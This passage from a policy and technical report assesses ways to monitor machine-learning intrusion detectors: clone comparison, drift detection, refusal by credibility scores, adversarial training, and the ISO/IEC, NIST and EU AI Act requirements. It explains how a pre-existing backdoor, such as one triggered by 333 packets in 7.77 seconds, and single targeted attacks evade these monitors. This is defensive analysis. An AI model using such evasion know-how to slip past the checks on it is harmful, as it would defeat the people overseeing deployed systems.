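An operator could repeat the original test every month on recent traffic, but this requires a lot of labelled data. Suppose the detection rate is 95% and the operator wants to notice a fall of two points. The measured rate typically varies by chance by about two points with 100 malicious flows, and by about 0.7 points with 1,000. If one flow in 100 is malicious, analysts would have to label about 100,000 randomly chosen flows to find 1,000 malicious ones.

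An operator's staff could save work by checking only the flows that the detector flagged. This reveals false alarms but no missed attacks, so a detector that flags less and less could seem to improve. Staged attacks give the operator malicious flows with known labels, but only of kinds that the staff already know.

An operator can also run a stability test on recent records without labelling them. The test can show that packet loss has become more harmful, but not that the detector has started to miss a new attack.

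### In-house development and adversarial training

Taddeo and colleagues made three proposals for standards and certification: in-house development of critical systems by reliable suppliers, adversarial training for every such system, and constant monitoring of each system by comparison with a clone. They accept that these measures may be too expensive for ordinary commercial products and that smaller firms may adopt them only in part, but they want all three for national security and defence.

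In-house development mainly addresses attacks through outside services, such as a breach at a cloud provider that can give an attacker both the model and its training data. But the proposal would rule out many newer detectors. The log detector built on Llama2-7B and the agents that search code for flaws depend on models that another company trained on data the user can't inspect. Controlling the data reduces the opportunities for poisoning, but a supplier that collects all its own data may have very few examples of attacks, and its analysts can mislabel them, as in the example of the theft that went unnoticed for three months.

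Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has altered to fool it. In its usual mathematical form, developers look for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss $L$ (a measure of error) when an attacker has chosen the worst change $\delta$ to each input:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\| \le b} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Software runs an attack on the current model, adds the altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data, updates the model and repeats. Developers have to choose the size limit $b$ and the attack used to find $\delta$. If the attack is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. Taddeo and colleagues acknowledge this and want standards to set how refined the attacking model must be, but they don't suggest a level.

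The experiments by Alatawi and by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, support this caution. The formula also covers only small input changes, so developers have to separately add large accidental errors, such as a parser getting a unit wrong, to the training data.

### What can a clone reveal?

Under the third proposal, the supplier keeps a clone of the deployed system in controlled conditions. Taddeo and colleagues distinguish this from a digital twin, which is a virtual simulation, because the clone is the same system. The clone's behaviour is the baseline, and a divergence between the two triggers an alert whose level depends on its size. Taddeo and colleagues want the comparison to run continuously.

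The proposal doesn't specify which inputs the clone receives. If it gets a copy of every live record and neither system learns after deployment, the two should give identical verdicts. If they disagree, someone may have changed the deployed model, or it may be running different software. Comparing the two model files would catch many such changes immediately, whereas comparing verdicts reveals a change only when a record arrives on which the models differ.

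The clone can't reveal a fault that existed before the supplier made the copy. If the network detector contains the backdoor triggered by 333 packets in 7.77 seconds, so does the clone, and both label that flow harmless. An attacker's disguise fools both systems for the same reason. To help against accidental errors in the data, the clone would need a second sensor, so that both systems don't read the same damaged record.

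If the clone instead receives only staged inputs, the supplier can't compare individual verdicts and has to compare totals such as the share of flagged flows. The live system might flag more flows because an attacker has changed it or because there are more attacks that day. A system that keeps learning should also diverge from a frozen clone as it adapts, so a growing difference could mean either useful learning or poisoning.

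### The cost of a zero threshold

Identical models can give different results for harmless reasons. ISO/IEC's draft says that fitting a neural network to particular hardware can change the precision of its arithmetic, and that the order of calculations can also affect the result. If the detector flags scores above 0.5, one machine might compute 0.5000001 and another 0.4999999 for the same flow. The draft recommends testing whether the model still meets its robustness thresholds after such changes.

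Suppose the systems make a million decisions a day and disagree harmlessly on 0.001% of them. A zero threshold would produce ten false alerts a day, or 3,650 a year. If someone tampers with the system once that year and causes one disagreement, analysts have to find that disagreement among thousands of harmless ones. Language models could produce far more false alerts because their answers to identical requests can differ.

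The supplier could raise an alert only when there are more than 20 disagreements in a day. If harmless disagreements occur independently and average ten a day, they would trigger a false alert about once in 21 months. But an attacker who needs only one wrong verdict would go unnoticed on more than 99% of days. The limit would therefore help detect a fault that affects many records but would usually miss a carefully targeted attack, the kind Taddeo and colleagues fear most.

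Harmless disagreements of this kind could still occur if their first two requirements were met, because training a model in-house doesn't affect how two machines round numbers. They thought meeting those requirements might make a zero threshold workable.

### Attack exercises

The best reply to these objections is that the clone would undergo regular exercises that simulate real attacks, as Taddeo and colleagues propose. A team can attack a clone far more freely than it can attack a system that protects a hospital, and an exercise that happened to include a backdoor's trigger would expose the backdoor even if both copies behaved identically. The exercises can also include attack methods that nobody knew when the supplier first tested the detector.

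This reply partly succeeds because a team can keep testing the clone, but the benefit then comes from the tests rather than from comparing the clone with the deployed system. The tests also have the limits described earlier, and a team is very unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by trying likely attacks. The 2019 article reports no trial of clone monitoring, so it doesn't show how many real faults the method would find or how many false alerts it would cause.

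### Drift detectors and refusals

Other monitors track the data or the model's uncertainty. A drift detector compares recent inputs with the training data, for example by checking whether the distribution of flow durations has changed. It needs no labels and can detect a new video service or a sensor that suddenly loses half its packets. It can also raise false alerts, since a change in traffic doesn't necessarily affect the model's verdicts. It can miss a single disguised theft among a million flows, because one flow hardly changes any distribution.

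A system can also refuse to decide on individual records. Transcend, which Roberto Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017, uses this approach for malware classifiers that face drift. It measures how strange a new item is compared with known examples of the class that the classifier chose. In simplified form, the item's credibility is

$$p(x) = \frac{\text{number of known examples at least as strange as } x}{\text{number of known examples}}$$

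Suppose the detector labels a flow harmless, but only five of 1,000 known harmless flows are at least as strange as this one. The label's credibility is then 0.5%. If the company had set the minimum at 1%, the system would withhold the label and send the flow to an analyst.

By design, such a limit also rejects about 1% of ordinary harmless flows. With a million of these a day, that is 10,000 referrals, 1,000 times the clone's ten false alerts. The company could lower the limit to 0.001%, but it would then need at least 100,000 known examples to measure credibility that low, and the system would reject far fewer strange flows.

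The methods can be compared for a detector that does not learn in use, with a clone that receives the same records:

| Problem | Clone | Drift detector | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the deployed model | Yes, once the verdicts differ | No | Unreliable |
| The model had a backdoor before copying | No | No | Only if the triggering flow looks strange |
| Ordinary traffic changes | No | Usually | Often, through more refusals |
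| The sensor loses many packets | No | Usually | Only if the flows look strange |
| One attacker disguises a theft | No | No | Only if the flow looks strange |

The overloaded sensor's record of a four-second, 21-kilobyte flow would pass all three checks, because it looks ordinary and both copies of the detector read the same data.

A company could also run a second detector that someone else trained on different data, which might not share the first detector's backdoor or blind spots. But if each detector is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 1.98% of records. At a million records a day, that is 19,800 disagreements, which would take a lot of work to investigate.

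### The ISO/IEC series on neural networks

When Taddeo and colleagues wrote their article, ISO/IEC had only proposed the first document of the 24029 series. That document, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background on existing ways to assess neural networks. European standards bodies adopted it as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

Part 2, which ISO (2023) published as a full international standard, covers formal methods, such as the solvers and interval analysis described earlier. An assessment can end with a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

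ISO's catalogue still listed Part 3, on statistical methods, as a draft in June 2026. The draft had reached the "close of voting" stage on 28 April, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for the ISO/IEC project. A Luxembourg government sheet from July 2026 lists the whole series among published standards, but that probably means only the first two parts.

The December 2025 text of ISO/IEC's draft follows a system from its first plans to its retirement. These are its main duties:

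| Stage | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Define the domain of use, the robustness objectives and how to measure them, and document the risks to robustness |
| Development | Describe the data, and set and justify new thresholds if new risks appear |
| Testing | Check each part of the domain against its threshold, test perturbations singly where possible, and also test meaningful combinations |
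| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and repeat the assessment with the same thresholds |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original tests and document how the network and its domain have changed |

The organisation has to specify the perturbations before it can carry out this plan. The draft recommends a formal description of their type, variability and intensity, with a justification. Developers can start from the intended domain and work out what could go wrong, for example by listing types of weather for a self-driving car. They can also start from failures in the field and add the unexpected errors they find. For a network detector, using both methods would mean testing it with the packet loss given in the sensor's specification and with a clock error that an engineer found in the field.

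If a network continues to learn, the organisation must test each updated version on both the new and the previous data. This would reveal, for example, whether a detector that has adapted to this year's attacks can no longer detect last year's.

The draft gives no numerical threshold. Organisations must set and justify their own in advance, based on the task, domain, context and existing good practice. If they don't set one during planning, they must do so during development, after measuring a baseline. One supplier could therefore allow the detection rate to fall by 2 percentage points and another by 20, and both could follow the standard if they documented their reasons. A single threshold for every system would make little sense, because the right tolerance depends on the use. But without one, buyers can't compare products based only on whether the suppliers followed the standard.

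The draft is partly in line with the 2019 proposals on monitoring. It asks for repeated assessment at a frequency that depends on the risk, while Taddeo and colleagues want constant monitoring, and it does not require a clone. Its introduction also keeps the goal they criticised by calling robustness assessment a key step in building trust. The series covers only neural networks, so it excludes the random forests and other tree-based detectors in many of the experiments above.

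### NIST guidance and DARPA's programme

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It describes robustness as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances. Under the framework, a robust system should also limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. The framework recommends that organisations monitor systems in production, but it sets no numerical limit for a loss of accuracy.

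NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and covers poisoning and altered inputs. It describes adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the most promising defences against altered inputs, but warns that the first two can reduce accuracy and that verification requires a lot of computation. In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI systems and to using AI for cyber defence.

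Taddeo and colleagues also mentioned Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, a new programme from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme's researchers released Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, as well as teaching material and a set of photographs of printed patterns that mislead object detectors. They also contributed to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one of the few active packages in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues. DARPA planned to finish the programme in fiscal year 2024 and pass its results to the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI.

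The programme's most visible public results are tools that make tests easier to repeat. These help researchers compare defences fairly, which requires the same attacks and settings, but much of the material concerns images rather than network flows or logs. Despite its name, the programme did not produce a general guarantee of robustness.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article names backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this.

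A separate paragraph of the Act requires suppliers to take measures, where appropriate, against attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components or inputs designed to cause mistakes. The law thus allows outside components, which the 2019 proposal for in-house development would largely exclude from critical systems. The Act also requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after it goes on the market, but it doesn't mention clones.

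Article 15 contains no numerical threshold either. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Another article requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the supplier tested and that users can expect, so buyers should at least see what the supplier claims.

Most of the detectors described in this report probably don't fall under Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of water, gas, heating and electricity supply, but recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An intrusion detector that only warns a power company's analysts would therefore normally not be high-risk, though a system that also shuts down equipment to prevent physical harm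 might be.

Whether the Act's list covers face recognition at a door also depends on the system's purpose. The list includes remote biometric identification, but not systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where Taddeo and colleagues thought strict control most necessary. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers commercial intrusion detectors and antivirus software. It mainly requires these products to be secure themselves and sets no test of how damaged records affect their results.

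A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as machinery.

### The missing European standard

Companies can show that they meet such duties by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities assume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Companies may use other methods, but they have to show that those methods are good enough. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to help write the standards, lists robustness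 as the seventh item in the Commission's request.

The committee first planned to cover robustness together with accuracy. A comment period on the draft covering both closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). By July, the plan had changed. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), the Luxembourg sheet, describes part 2 of the same series as a standard on transparency and lists no major project on robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate fifth part on robustness.

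Work on related standards is further along. The committee has published EN 18286, which covers quality management for the AI Act. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026. Its scope includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on weaknesses specific to AI, so it may help with altered inputs and poisoning. It is less likely to specify how many lost packets a detector should tolerate.

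The robustness project began less than 16 months before the December 2027 date. In that time, the committee must agree on a text, consult the public and hold a vote, and the Commission must assess the result before the Official Journal can list it. If they don't finish in time, suppliers will have to choose their own tests and thresholds and defend them to the authorities, perhaps using ISO/IEC's draft as a guide.
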